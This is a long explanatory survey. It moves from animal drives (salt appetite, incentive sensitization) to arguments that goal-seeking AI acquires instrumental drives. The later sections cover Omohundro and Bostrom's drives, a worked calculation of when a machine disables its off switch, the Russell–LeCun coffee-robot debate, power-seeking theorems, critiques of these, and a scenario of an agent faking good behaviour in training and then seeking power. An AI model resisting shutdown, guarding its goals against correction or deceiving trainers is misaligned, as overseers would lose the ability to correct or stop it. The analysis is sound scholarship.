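Dickinson and Nicholas's salt experiments look like a counterexample to Byrnes's explanation. Their rats had to walk from the lever to the drink, yet a first shortage of sodium immediately increased their pressing. *Irrelevant Incentive Learning during Instrumental Conditioning* (Dickinson and Nicholas, 1983) describes four experiments with rats that learned to press the lever while thirsty. In the first, rats that had earned a sodium solution later pressed faster than rats that had earned a different solution when they were short of sodium, but not when they were short of food or water.

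In the other three, rats that had earned salt by pressing did not clearly press more than rats that had received it for free, whether the free and earned drinks alternated within a session or between sessions. Byrnes's account requires this, because the salt came too long after the press for the prediction to attach to the lever. The chamber could produce the prediction without delay.

The standard account explains the result just as well. Dickinson and Nicholas concluded that the link between pressing and salt did not play a major role, which leaves the Pavlovian link between the chamber and salt. To separate the two accounts, researchers could train rats with a salt cue that ends several seconds before the salt arrives, and continue until the rats avoid it as strongly as Robinson and Berridge's rats avoided their lever. If the timing of the cue is decisive, a sodium shortage should make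 this cue much less attractive than one that lasts until the salt arrives. If any Pavlovian cue is enough, the two cues should become about equally attractive.

On either account, a change in need can alter motivation without altering learned values, as κ does in Zhang and colleagues' model. But this works best for cues and actions close to the reward. For more distant actions, the animal usually has to learn a separate value for each need state. Once it has learned these values, its behavior again follows the need without further learning.

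### Salt appetite that grows with each shortage

A bodily drive normally fades when the body recovers, but a sodium shortage can strengthen the appetite for salt that the next shortage produces. *Salt appetite*, Stellar's lecture on work from Alan Epstein's laboratory, describes rats that lost sodium twice, a week apart. Given a 3% salt solution for two hours, they drank almost twice as much after the second loss as after the first.

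The increase also appeared in rats that had no salt solution during the first shortage and recovered by eating their normal food. These rats could not have learned from that shortage that drinking salt helps, but their food contained salt, so they could still have learned something about its taste. Learning became a less likely explanation when the researchers gave rats aldosterone and angiotensin II, the hormones that normally rise during a shortage, without depleting them of sodium. These rats also drank more when they later had their first real shortage.

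The lasting change here seems to be in sensitivity to the need. Stellar reports that depletion causes a long-lasting increase in one type of angiotensin receptor in the brain, which could make the same hormone signal produce a stronger appetite.

After four sodium depletions, rats also drank substantial amounts of 3% salt solution every day even though they had enough sodium, which greater sensitivity to a shortage cannot explain. Females drank nearly twice as much as males. Damage to a forebrain region rich in angiotensin receptors greatly reduced the appetite that follows sodium loss but did not affect this extra drinking, so the two probably depend on partly different circuits. The rats' set point for sodium might have risen, or salt might have become more pleasant to them, but the experiments do not show which.

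### A day of strong saline

Drinking salt can also have the opposite effect. In *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014) gave rats nothing to drink for 24 hours except a 2% salt solution. A week later, the rats could choose between water and a 0.9% solution, about as salty as their blood. Rats that had never drunk the 2% solution strongly preferred the 0.9% solution, but these rats preferred water, and still did 35 days after drinking the 2% solution. They avoided salt solutions as weak as 0.0125%, but liked sugar water as much as before.

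Neither a day without any fluid nor a day of very salty food with water available had this effect, so severe thirst or excess sodium alone is not enough to cause it. Greenwood and colleagues propose that the strong solution made the rats feel unwell and that they learned to avoid its taste, as rats do after lithium chloride. This would be a change in stored value.

The researchers also found changes in gene activity in the hypothalamus that lasted at least a week, and suggest these could be involved. But many of the changes also occurred in rats that had gone without fluid, and those rats did not avoid salt.

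It is still unknown whether the rats had become less sensitive to a need for sodium. An injection of angiotensin II made them drink but did not restore their preference for the mild saline. But a single injection of the hormone under the skin mainly causes thirst, and Greenwood and colleagues did not test the rats during a sodium shortage. Robinson and Berridge's rats had also learned to find strong salt disgusting, and a shortage reversed that overnight. The same might happen here, and the old aversion would then have little effect when the animal needed salt.

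### Foods first met while hungry

An animal's needs when it learns about a food can also affect how much it values that food later. The Oxford zoologist Alex Kacelnik and colleagues let starlings learn about two equally good food sources, one while hungry and the other after they had eaten. When the birds could choose between them, they preferred the source they had learned about while hungry, whether or not they were hungry at the time. In a later experiment, starlings sometimes preferred a source with a longer wait for food because they had learned about it while hungry. Desert locusts, whose nervous systems are very different from those of birds, also preferred a food cue they had learned while hungry.

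This is the clearest case of a change in stored value. If hunger had only made the birds more sensitive to food, it would have affected both sources equally, and their preference should have depended on how hungry they were when choosing.

Keramati and Gutkin's definition of reward can produce the same effect, because the same meal brings a larger reward when the deficit is larger. An animal that stores these rewards as values will later prefer the source it used when hungry, even though both sources supply the same amount of food. An animal that stored only the amounts, and worked out their worth when it had to choose, would have no preference. The starlings therefore seem to have stored some record of how good the food was at the time. Lopez and colleagues' rats may have done the same when they kept pressing for a drink they had only had while thirsty.

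### Sensitization in addiction

Berridge and Robinson attribute part of addiction to a lasting change in sensitivity, which they call *incentive sensitization*. In their theory, repeated use of some drugs makes the brain's dopamine systems react more strongly to the drugs and to cues for them. The cues then trigger stronger "wanting", even if the person enjoys the drug no more than before.

Some of the best evidence comes from the rats that learned two successive cues for sugar. After learning the cues, some received repeated doses of amphetamine. When researchers later tested them without the drug, neurons in the ventral pallidum responded more strongly to the second cue, the one just before the sugar. The rats had learned nothing new about the cues in the meantime, so a change in learned value probably doesn't explain the stronger response.

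Sensitization, however, strengthens the response to cues for reward rather than to a bodily need. The rats responded more strongly to a cue for sugar, and they were not short of anything that amphetamine supplies. In the enlarged salt appetite, by contrast, the brain apparently reacts more strongly to hormones that signal a real shortage.

Sensitization may not be the only lasting effect of such drugs. Nelson and Killcross reported in 2006 that rats previously exposed to amphetamine formed habits unusually early, and kept pressing a lever for food after the food had lost its value. These effects are harder to tell apart in people. Someone who has used a drug for years has had many chances to learn its value, form habits around it and become sensitized to its cues, and all three could make the person seek the drug again.

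## The argument that goal-seeking machines acquire drives nobody programmed

A rat's salt appetite depends on neurons and hormones that evolved to detect a shortage. In a 2008 paper, Omohundro argues that machines could acquire drives without such mechanisms, simply by pursuing goals and working out what would help achieve them. He says these drives will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design".

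### Omohundro's argument

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. The goal can be anything, and the system can use any technology, from a neural network to a theorem prover. The argument applies once the system can change its own software or hardware and predict the effects.

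The first drive is self-improvement. Finding a better chess algorithm takes effort once but helps in every later game, so a chess machine that can foresee this has a reason to improve itself. But if the machine accidentally altered its goal while rewriting its code, everything it did afterward would serve the wrong goal. Omohundro therefore expects it to study its own design before changing it, and to spell out any goal that its builders left implicit.

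Omohundro allows hardly any exceptions to this drive. If designers put a barrier around the code, the machine would treat it as another problem to solve. If they gave the machine a revulsion against changing its code, it might build a second machine to do the forbidden computations. But this argument works only if the revulsion is limited to changes in the machine's own code. A machine averse to increasing its abilities by any means would have no reason to build the second machine.

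In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a machine would have the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as people have, and suggests that this caution could outweigh the drive to self-improve. Suppose a machine that makes paperclips builds a better one and copies its own goal into it. If each machine's goal counts only the paperclips it makes itself, the two will compete for the same steel, and the newer one is likely to win. Salib expects machines of roughly human ability to recognize this danger before they can solve it, and therefore to put off improving themselves.

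Omohundro next argues that a self-improving machine will become more rational. Economists use a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. According to the expected utility theorem, others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it were maximizing the average value of a utility function, given its beliefs. Omohundro's example of an exploitable agent is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If this person starts in New York and pays $10 for each move to a preferred city, after three moves they are back in New York and have spent $30.

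Competitors in markets and in nature exploit only the weaknesses they have found. A machine that can examine its own design could look for all of its weaknesses in advance, so Omohundro expects it to come close to the economists' ideal of a rational agent. He makes an exception for flaws that would take too many resources to remove. Bostrom adds that an agent loses little by having slightly inconsistent beliefs if it never bets or never meets a clever bookmaker.

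A machine that judges every change by its present goal will judge changes to that goal in the same way. If someone tried to make the chess robot value checkers too, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro's talk gives three exceptions to this drive to preserve goals:

- The goal may refer to the machine's own stored goal. A machine that wanted its stored utility function to equal zero for as long as possible would do best by rewriting it.
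- A complicated goal may take up a lot of memory, so the machine might delete parts that will probably never matter.
- A new goal may deter enemies. If a machine visibly acquires a desire for revenge, even at its own expense, others have more reason to leave it alone.

In 2013 Omohundro added that a machine might accept a change to its goal to avoid something worse. For example, a defeated military system might accept a new goal that keeps part of the old one if it would otherwise be destroyed.

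The machine may also have to protect its way of measuring success. If the chess robot's goal is to raise the number in its win counter, it can change the number without playing chess. Omohundro compares this to rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and ignored food. A robot whose goal is to win real games has a reason to keep the counter accurate, because a false count wouldn't help it win.

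The argument for self-protection is that a chess robot cannot win games while unplugged, and nothing in the goal of winning at chess counts against harming anyone who tries to unplug it. Omohundro expects such machines to back up their data, harden their hardware and spread copies of themselves to different places. Having copies makes the loss of any one machine less serious, but each copy would still usually protect itself because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

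Finally, nearly every goal takes space, time, energy and matter. The chess robot could use more computers to search for moves and more money to hire tutors, and nothing in its goal requires it to pay rather than steal. It gains more from resources it acquires early, because it can use them for longer and keep them from rivals. It also has a reason to use its resources efficiently, by shifting memory or processing power to wherever an extra unit helps most. Some goals would work against these drives. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible.

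### Bostrom's restatement

Bostrom keeps the main idea but does not rely on the claim that powerful machines will redesign themselves into ideal economic agents. He calls an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. This is more cautious than Omohundro's prediction, which covers almost every sufficiently powerful system.

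Bostrom pairs this argument with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. This means that a very intelligent machine might not give up a pointless goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach. If both are right, the machine could keep counting and also have reasons to take control of whatever would help it count.

Bostrom's restatement also changes some of the drives. He considers keeping the same goal more fundamental than keeping the same body for software that can copy itself or move to another computer, because any agent with that goal can carry on the work. He also says that the value of intelligence depends on the situation. An agent with reliable expert advice, for example, may not need much intelligence of its own, and a sea squirt larva digests part of its brain once it has found a suitable rock and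 attached itself permanently.

An agent's reason to acquire resources also depends on its situation. The effort may not be worthwhile if the agent can't easily gather and use them, or if rivals already own everything within reach. Bostrom makes his strongest claim about a superintelligent machine with no rivals. Even if its goals concerned only its home planet, it could use material from elsewhere to build defenses and computers.

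### A shutdown calculation

A small calculation shows how much the argument for self-protection depends on circumstances. Suppose a machine values only finishing a task. It always finishes if it stays on, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first, so its chance of success is 80%. Disabling the switch would remove that risk, but the time and effort required would lower its chance of success by 5 percentage points. That would still leave a 95% chance of success, so the machine disables the switch.

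More generally, let p be the chance of a shutdown, s the chance of success if the machine stays on, and c the success it gives up by taking the precaution. The machine compares two numbers:

leave the switch alone: (1 − p) × s

disable the switch: s − c

Disabling the switch is better whenever c is less than p × s. Here, c is 5 points and p × s is 20.

The value a machine assigns to its task doesn't affect the choice, because making the finished task worth ten times as much multiplies the expected value of both options by ten. A machine with only one goal has nothing to weigh against that goal, so even a trivial task can justify a drastic precaution.

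Changing the circumstances can reverse the choice. The table shows how fully the machine can expect to achieve its goal in each case.

| Case | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 95% |
| The task takes one hour instead of ten | 97.8% | 95% |
| The precaution costs 25 points | 80% | 75% |
| A replacement would finish 90% of interrupted tasks | 98% | 95% |
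| Accepting shutdown counts as much as finishing | 100% | 95% |

The one-hour case assumes that a shutdown is equally likely in every hour. The risk is then about 2.2%, which is less than the loss from taking the precaution. The precaution becomes worthwhile if the task lasts longer than about 2.3 hours. Taking a precaution might lose the machine 25 points if people were likely to notice it and stop the machine.

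The outcome in the last case depends on the exact value of accepting shutdown. The machine still disables the switch if accepting shutdown is worth less than 75% of a finished task, and it has a reason to get itself switched off if accepting shutdown is worth more than a finished task.

The conclusion therefore holds only if the task is unfinished, nobody else is likely to complete it, and a precaution would hinder it less than the risk the precaution removes. The goal must also give little or no weight to accepting shutdown. The machine needs no fear or wish to live, but its model of the world must include the switch and a way to disable it, and it must choose actions by their expected results. More capable machines would probably meet these conditions more often, since they could find precautions that interfere less with the task.

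Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University website, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves it searches. That is true of an ordinary chess program, because no board position represents the machine being unplugged. But Omohundro's robot plans actions in the physical world. The objection shows that more computing power alone would not turn an ordinary chess program into such a robot.

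### The dispute over the coffee robot

In 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, argued against this kind of fear in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. In their view, people connect intelligence with dominance because the two went together in primate evolution. They point out, however, that female orangutans are intelligent but do not seek dominance. They also argue that intelligence supplies the means to reach a goal but not the goal itself. Natural selection gave animals survival instincts, but AI systems did not evolve that way.

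LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others replied. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a machine's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person in the model might switch the machine off, and the machine has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button however small the risk, because c in the shutdown calculation is zero and any p above zero is enough.

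In an earlier essay in Scientific American, Russell argued that a machine's drive to preserve itself need not be innate or put there by people.

Zador answered that attacking people would be risky for any robot that was not all-powerful, because people might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. He added that an all-powerful robot would have countless other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. The first point is a good one, and it amounts to saying that c may be large. But with the force field example Zador concedes much of Russell's case, because a machine that nobody can switch off is one outcome Russell wants to avoid.

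LeCun replied that the robot loses its interest in survival once it has delivered the coffee. This point limits the argument, but it applies less to open-ended goals. Another participant, Elliot Olds, had given the example of a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans and other solitary animals would seek dominance. But a solitary animal may have little to gain from dominance, so its behavior doesn't show how strongly an agent would pursue something useful. In a machine with a single goal, the means to that goal can matter as much as the goal itself. They would matter less if the machine also had other goals, such as keeping the people around it safe.

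LeCun's main answer was that sensible engineers would include such safeguards, just as they put brakes in cars, and would correct a machine's goal if problems appeared. He cited Facebook, which had stopped choosing content to maximize clicks. LeCun considered this an ordinary correction, but Russell took it as evidence that competent people do give powerful systems the wrong goals. If Omohundro is right about goal preservation, a sufficiently capable machine, unlike Facebook's software, would also have a reason to resist correction.

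Zador and LeCun make a good case that intelligence does not by itself bring a desire to survive or dominate. Russell shows that a machine could resist shutdown without any such desire. These claims are compatible, and the remaining disagreement is about how likely people are to build a powerful machine with a bad goal and then fail to correct it. Russell's model can't be used to estimate that likelihood, because it assumes the bad goal. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a later assessment, doubts that the participants changed their minds much.

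Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* restates the evolutionary objection. Animals strive to stay alive because survival served reproduction, but no chess program resists a reboot just before checkmate. The essay recommends giving machines goals that apply only while they are running and that new instructions can always change. This could prevent a survival drive, but it doesn't show that machines with other goals would lack one. The essay accepts that machines would acquire a true survival drive if they reproduced and competed without human control.

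People still treat the two arguments as one. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes the writer Yuval Noah Harari telling an audience at Davos that evolution shows anything that wants to survive learns to lie, and that AI agents can "acquire the will to survive". The essay asks in response whether a machine can want anything. Russell's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because the coffee robot only has to choose actions by their predicted results.

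### How instrumental drives differ from hunger and thirst

A robot with a low battery can look hungry because it searches for a charger and stops once it has charged. But if the battery is at 10% and the remaining work will use only 5%, the robot has no reason to charge for that job. If a long job is coming, it may have a reason to charge even at 90%. Its reason to charge depends on the work ahead rather than on how far the battery is from a set point.

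| | Bodily drive | Instrumental drive |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Inherited circuits, which experience can adjust | Reasoning from a goal and a model of the world |
| Need state | Makes the drive stronger or weaker | Matters only if it affects the goal |
| Satiation | Usually comes as the need is met, sometimes earlier | Comes when more would no longer help |
| Loss of usefulness | The drive may continue | The drive should end when the agent recognizes the change |

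The two differ most in the last row. The rats that had been through four sodium shortages, for example, kept drinking strong salt water when they had plenty of sodium, whereas a machine that planned perfectly would not charge its battery for a canceled job.

Real agents may adjust more slowly, like the rats that kept pressing a lever for a drink when they were no longer thirsty. An artificial agent that relied on stored values could lag in the same way.

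Satiation is also less certain for a machine than the coffee example suggests. Bostrom argues that even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to check its count again and again, if it lost nothing by checking.

### How a means could become an end

In Omohundro's argument, a machine wants to survive only because survival is useful. Training could change that, because it rewards what a machine does regardless of why. Salib describes a cleaning robot that might learn to steal a vacuum cleaner when a house doesn't have one. Suppose getting a vacuum cleaner always leads to a clean room and a reward during training. One robot might want vacuum cleaners only for cleaning, while another also wants them for their own sake. Both would behave the same way in training, so they would be rewarded equally. In a house that was already clean, only the second robot would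 take a neighbor's vacuum cleaner.

Researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*. In the version Salib mentions, a subgoal that accompanied the intended goal becomes the machine's main goal.

A machine might begin to acquire a drive nobody programmed by learning from prediction errors. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for a clean room and gets the vacuum cleaner one step earlier. With a discount factor of 0.9, it learns to assign the vacuum cleaner a value of 9. If training then stops, that value stays the same even where vacuum cleaners are useless, because prediction errors no longer correct it. This value might produce only a habit. The robot would have a new final goal if it made new plans to get vacuum cleaners while knowing they wouldn't help it clean.

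Staying switched on could become valuable in the same way, but a machine that was never switched off during training could not have learned that value from experience.

People sometimes acquire new final goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. Evolution is a closer parallel to training. It favored animals that reproduced, and those animals came to want food and safety whether or not these lead to offspring.

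Zador and LeCun are right that AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, but training resembles it in shaping what a system pursues based on results. The Human Progress essay compares AI development to animal domestication, in which breeders select for obedience. Such selection would work against a survival drive, but only if developers could detect one.

A machine with a settled goal might try to prevent such a change, but a machine early in training may not yet have one to protect. If survival did become a final goal, LeCun's point about the coffee would no longer apply, and the robot would still resist being switched off after delivering the coffee.

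## How often different goals would favour power and survival

The shutdown calculation covered one machine with one goal, while Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of goals. Testing the thesis requires a way to count goals or give them probabilities. Researchers have tried several methods, and they disagree more about what the results imply for real machines than about the mathematics.

### Counting goals

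Suppose a machine can press one of two buttons. The first shuts it down permanently. The second keeps it running and lets it move to any of three end states, A, B or C, and stay there. The machine's preferences depend only on where it ends up. If its favourite end state is equally likely to be shutdown, A, B or C, it has a three in four chance of preferring the second button.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a more general result that doesn't require all favourites to be equally likely. They describe the machine's world as a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible states, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. They represent a goal as a *reward function*, which gives every state a number.

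The proof starts with a reward function that makes shutdown the best end state, then swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for A, B or C.

| Reward function | Shutdown | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | Shut down |
| Swapped with A | 5 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Keep running |
| Swapped with B | 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Keep running |
| Swapped with C | 0 | 5 | 3 | 10 | Keep running |

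Every reward function that favors shutdown has three variants like these, and no two such functions share a variant. Of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers, or any four different numbers, 6 favor shutdown and 18 favor staying on.

"Most goals" here means most arrangements of a given set of rewards. Turner and colleagues note that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice. Someone who expects designers to choose an arrangement that favours shutdown can accept the theorem and still expect the machine to shut down.

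Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent in a given state could do, on average, across many possible goals. Suppose each end state has a random reward between 0 and 1. A machine that has shut down gets 0.5 on average, because it must take whatever reward shutdown carries. A machine that can still choose among three end states gets 0.75 on average, because it can pick the one with the highest reward. Power in this sense is useful for many purposes, as money is, and need not involve control over anyone.

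The shutdown theorem applies in a world with a finite number of states, to an agent that always knows which state it is in and acts optimally to maximize its average reward over an endless future. An agent that cares only about its next step would compare shutdown with the single state that follows the second button, so its chance of staying on would drop to one half. Comparing other pairs of actions requires that the futures one action opens include a copy of the futures the other opens, with the states relabeled. Irregular chance events can prevent this match.

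Seeking power can also delay an agent in reaching its goal. Turner and colleagues describe a world in which an agent can reach three end states by one path and only two of those three by another. The first path gives the agent more power (0.75 versus 0.67), but it is the better first move for only a third of goals. For the rest, the agent does better to go straight to the end state it wants.

### Resources in places the agent doesn't care about

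An earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), models a universe of separate regions instead of counting goals. The agent's actions in each region can use up or produce resources, and it can spend resources from one region in another. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region.

Suppose such an agent runs a factory and is indifferent to a nearby meadow. Covering the meadow with solar panels takes 10 units of energy that the factory isn't using. The panels return those 10 units and then supply 5 more every day. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan that replaces the resources it uses in this way a *cheap lunch*. They prove that an agent that was leaving the meadow alone can add such a plan without lowering its utility. If the factory can use the extra energy, building the panels raises the agent's utility.

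In this model, an agent that doesn't care about a region has no reason to spare it, so a powerful machine might not simply ignore the people living there. The agent trades with others only while it gains more from trade than from taking their resources. Even an agent that places some value on the region where people live might interfere with it.

The result depends on the agent being able to take the resources easily. It also depends on the goal, because an agent that counted damage to the meadow as a loss might leave it alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model supports Omohundro only as far as such simple models apply to reality.

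### Agents that learn

Real agents rarely find the best possible plan. Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that the counting argument works even when an agent's plan isn't the best one. The argument requires a *retargetable* decision procedure, meaning that a change of settings, such as a new reward function, can redirect the agent to a different outcome. If every setting that leads to shutdown has n distinct variants that lead elsewhere, at least n times as many settings avoid shutdown as lead to it. In the four-state example, n is 3.

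A procedure that always picks the same outcome is not retargetable, and neither is a learner that cannot find the alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room, whatever rewards the items carry. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If a key in the first room carries a higher reward than the sword, the algorithm stays in that room, but swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more capable algorithms are generally easier to redirect, and would therefore show stronger tendencies to stay alive and keep options open.

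How often goals favour survival depends on whether the rewards are for outcomes or for moves. Suppose the player will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder, which is one of five possible first moves. If the rewards are for final outcomes, most arrangements of them favour the ladder, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. If the rewards are for the first move itself, most arrangements favour a fatal move, because four of the five are fatal. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents rewarded for moves less worrying, but also less useful.

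Both papers by Turner count the reward functions people might give an agent. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count the goals an agent might learn in training. Training rules out any goal that would have led to different behavior, and they call the remaining goals *training-compatible*. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit that training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

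Suppose a trained agent enters a situation unlike any in its training and can either shut down or carry on. Its past behavior doesn't limit how it might value states it has never visited, so swapping those values in a goal compatible with its training produces another compatible goal. Krakovna and Kramar prove that at least n/(n + 1) of these goals favor avoiding shutdown, where n is the number of new states that the agent can reach and keep returning to. With three such states, the share is at least three quarters.

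Being able to return to a state matters because, in this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. If shutdown is worth 10, state A is worth 3 per visit, and the agent's future visits to A add up to 2 after discounting, then shutdown is better because A yields only 6. If the two values are swapped, A yields 20 and shutdown yields 3. A state counts toward n only if its discounted visits add up to more than 1, so fewer states give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown if it discounts the future heavily.

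Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent cannot get back to any state it knew from training. If rewards could be negative, shutting down might be the best way to stop further losses.

### Training does not pick goals at random

The assumption of a random pick is the most doubtful. If training worked that way, nothing an agent learned would carry over to new situations, so an agent that had accepted shutdown in a thousand training situations would be no more likely to accept it in a new one. Trained systems usually carry over much of what they learn, which is a large part of why they are useful. Only experiments can show how well an acceptance of shutdown carries over.

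The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar objection to the original theorem. Someone who could either help an old woman across the street or rob her might value helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have had those preferences. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more ways to assign the numbers so that a crime ranks highest, but it hardly makes this person more likely to commit a crime.

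Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how one divides the world into states. In one example, *Dreamland* replaces the shutdown state. Dreamland is a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland contains 12 end states and the running machine still has three, then 12 of the 15 possible favorites are in Dreamland, and most goals favor going there.

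Thorstad argues that this leaves the theorem's defenders with two bad options. If most agents would choose Dreamland, people have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead value all the sheep-counting states about equally, the number of states is a poor guide to what it prefers, which undermines the original argument too.

The second answer is more plausible. A machine might still distinguish many states of the outside world while treating all ways of being off as the same, because its goal concerns the outside world. But then the argument for staying on depends on what the goal is about rather than on the number of states.

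Defenders of the theorems can reply that designers may not do much better than chance. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to write good reward functions, but suspect that it is hard to write one without harmful incentives. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could even reinforce goals that lead to power-seeking. Suppose an agent has a far-reaching goal of its own and can predict what its supervisors would penalize. It behaves well in training to avoid the penalties and so earns high rewards, which strengthen the goal behind its good behavior. Once it detects that training is over, it seeks power more directly.

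If this is right, harmful goals could be more common than they would be if goals were drawn at random. But the process can start only in an agent that already has such a goal and understands its own situation, so it doesn't explain where the goal came from.

Another reply avoids assigning probabilities to goals. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that if a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown or the chance that people will replace the goal makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. Even a machine that cared about human welfare could therefore have a reason to make people less likely to override it.

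Clark limits this argument to agents that regard their goal as settled and see no value in correction. An agent unsure whether it has the right goal, or whether it is pursuing that goal competently, may do better to leave people in charge. Clark also concedes that predicting behavior requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

### What an argument for catastrophe would need

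Thorstad's main criticism is that arguments for catastrophe rely on a much stronger thesis than their supporters have defended. Thorstad separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would make success more likely for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and disastrously lose power.

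Goal Realization doesn't imply Goal Pursuit, because agents usually care about several things. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds a claim about degree. Most people want some money, few would rob for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people in them.

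The theorems mostly support Goal Realization. An agent with more power in Turner's sense is better able to achieve its goals, which could include saving whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They also write that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

Thorstad argues that the shutdown results belong at a later stage of the argument. They help answer the objection that people could switch off a machine that was trying to take over, but they don't show that a machine would try. This is a fair criticism of the argument for catastrophe, but a machine that resists shutdown could do serious harm without trying to take over.

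The informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit starts from the difficulty of giving machines the right goals. Thorstad replies that small errors are not enough to support it. A machine that values green tea slightly too much has the wrong goals but doesn't threaten humanity. The argument works only if the machine gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or values something else enough to outweigh it.

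Thorstad doubts that training will go so badly wrong. Many of the known failures come from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys and ignored the chests they opened. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, the model answered no and gave moral reasons.

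The GPT-4o conversation is weak evidence because it shows only that a model can recognize an obviously terrible plan, not how an agent will behave during a long task with tools and a score to maximize. Thorstad's logical point is stronger. None of these theorems establishes the step from Goal Realization to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which requires evidence about what particular machines value.

### What an agent with random desires would choose

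In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent, Sia, that has random desires and acts rationally on them. Gallow finds that Sia is biased toward choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more options later.

A small example shows how such biases arise. Suppose Sia can choose world A, world B, or a coin flip between worlds C and D. Each world's value to Sia is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The coin flip is worth the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single random number. The coin flip is therefore the best of the three options about 29% of the time, rather than 33%.

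Suppose that Sia can either take world A or wait and choose between B and C. Waiting is better 67% of the time. If each of the later options is a coin flip between two new worlds, the figure falls to 62%. The bias toward having more options and the bias against chance can thus conflict. In a reply to critics, Gallow accepts this and says it is hard to tell which would be stronger in a particular decision.

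Gallow finds no such bias toward survival, and concludes that we should not give "better than even odds" to Sia making choices that promote its own survival. Clark quotes this conclusion but disagrees with Gallow about how much it matters.

All of this assumes that we can't infer how much Sia values one world from how much it values others. Real goals are unlikely to work like that. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably also like a world with a million and one. Gallow reasonably asks critics which probabilities they would use instead, but the need to choose shows how much the conclusion depends on facts about the agent's goals, which instrumental convergence was supposed to make unnecessary.

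Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis and assumes less about how goals are distributed. In Tarsney's model, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Its utilities are random, with no outcome favored in advance, and it can have any pattern of preferences except indifference to everything. Tarsney measures power by the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome.

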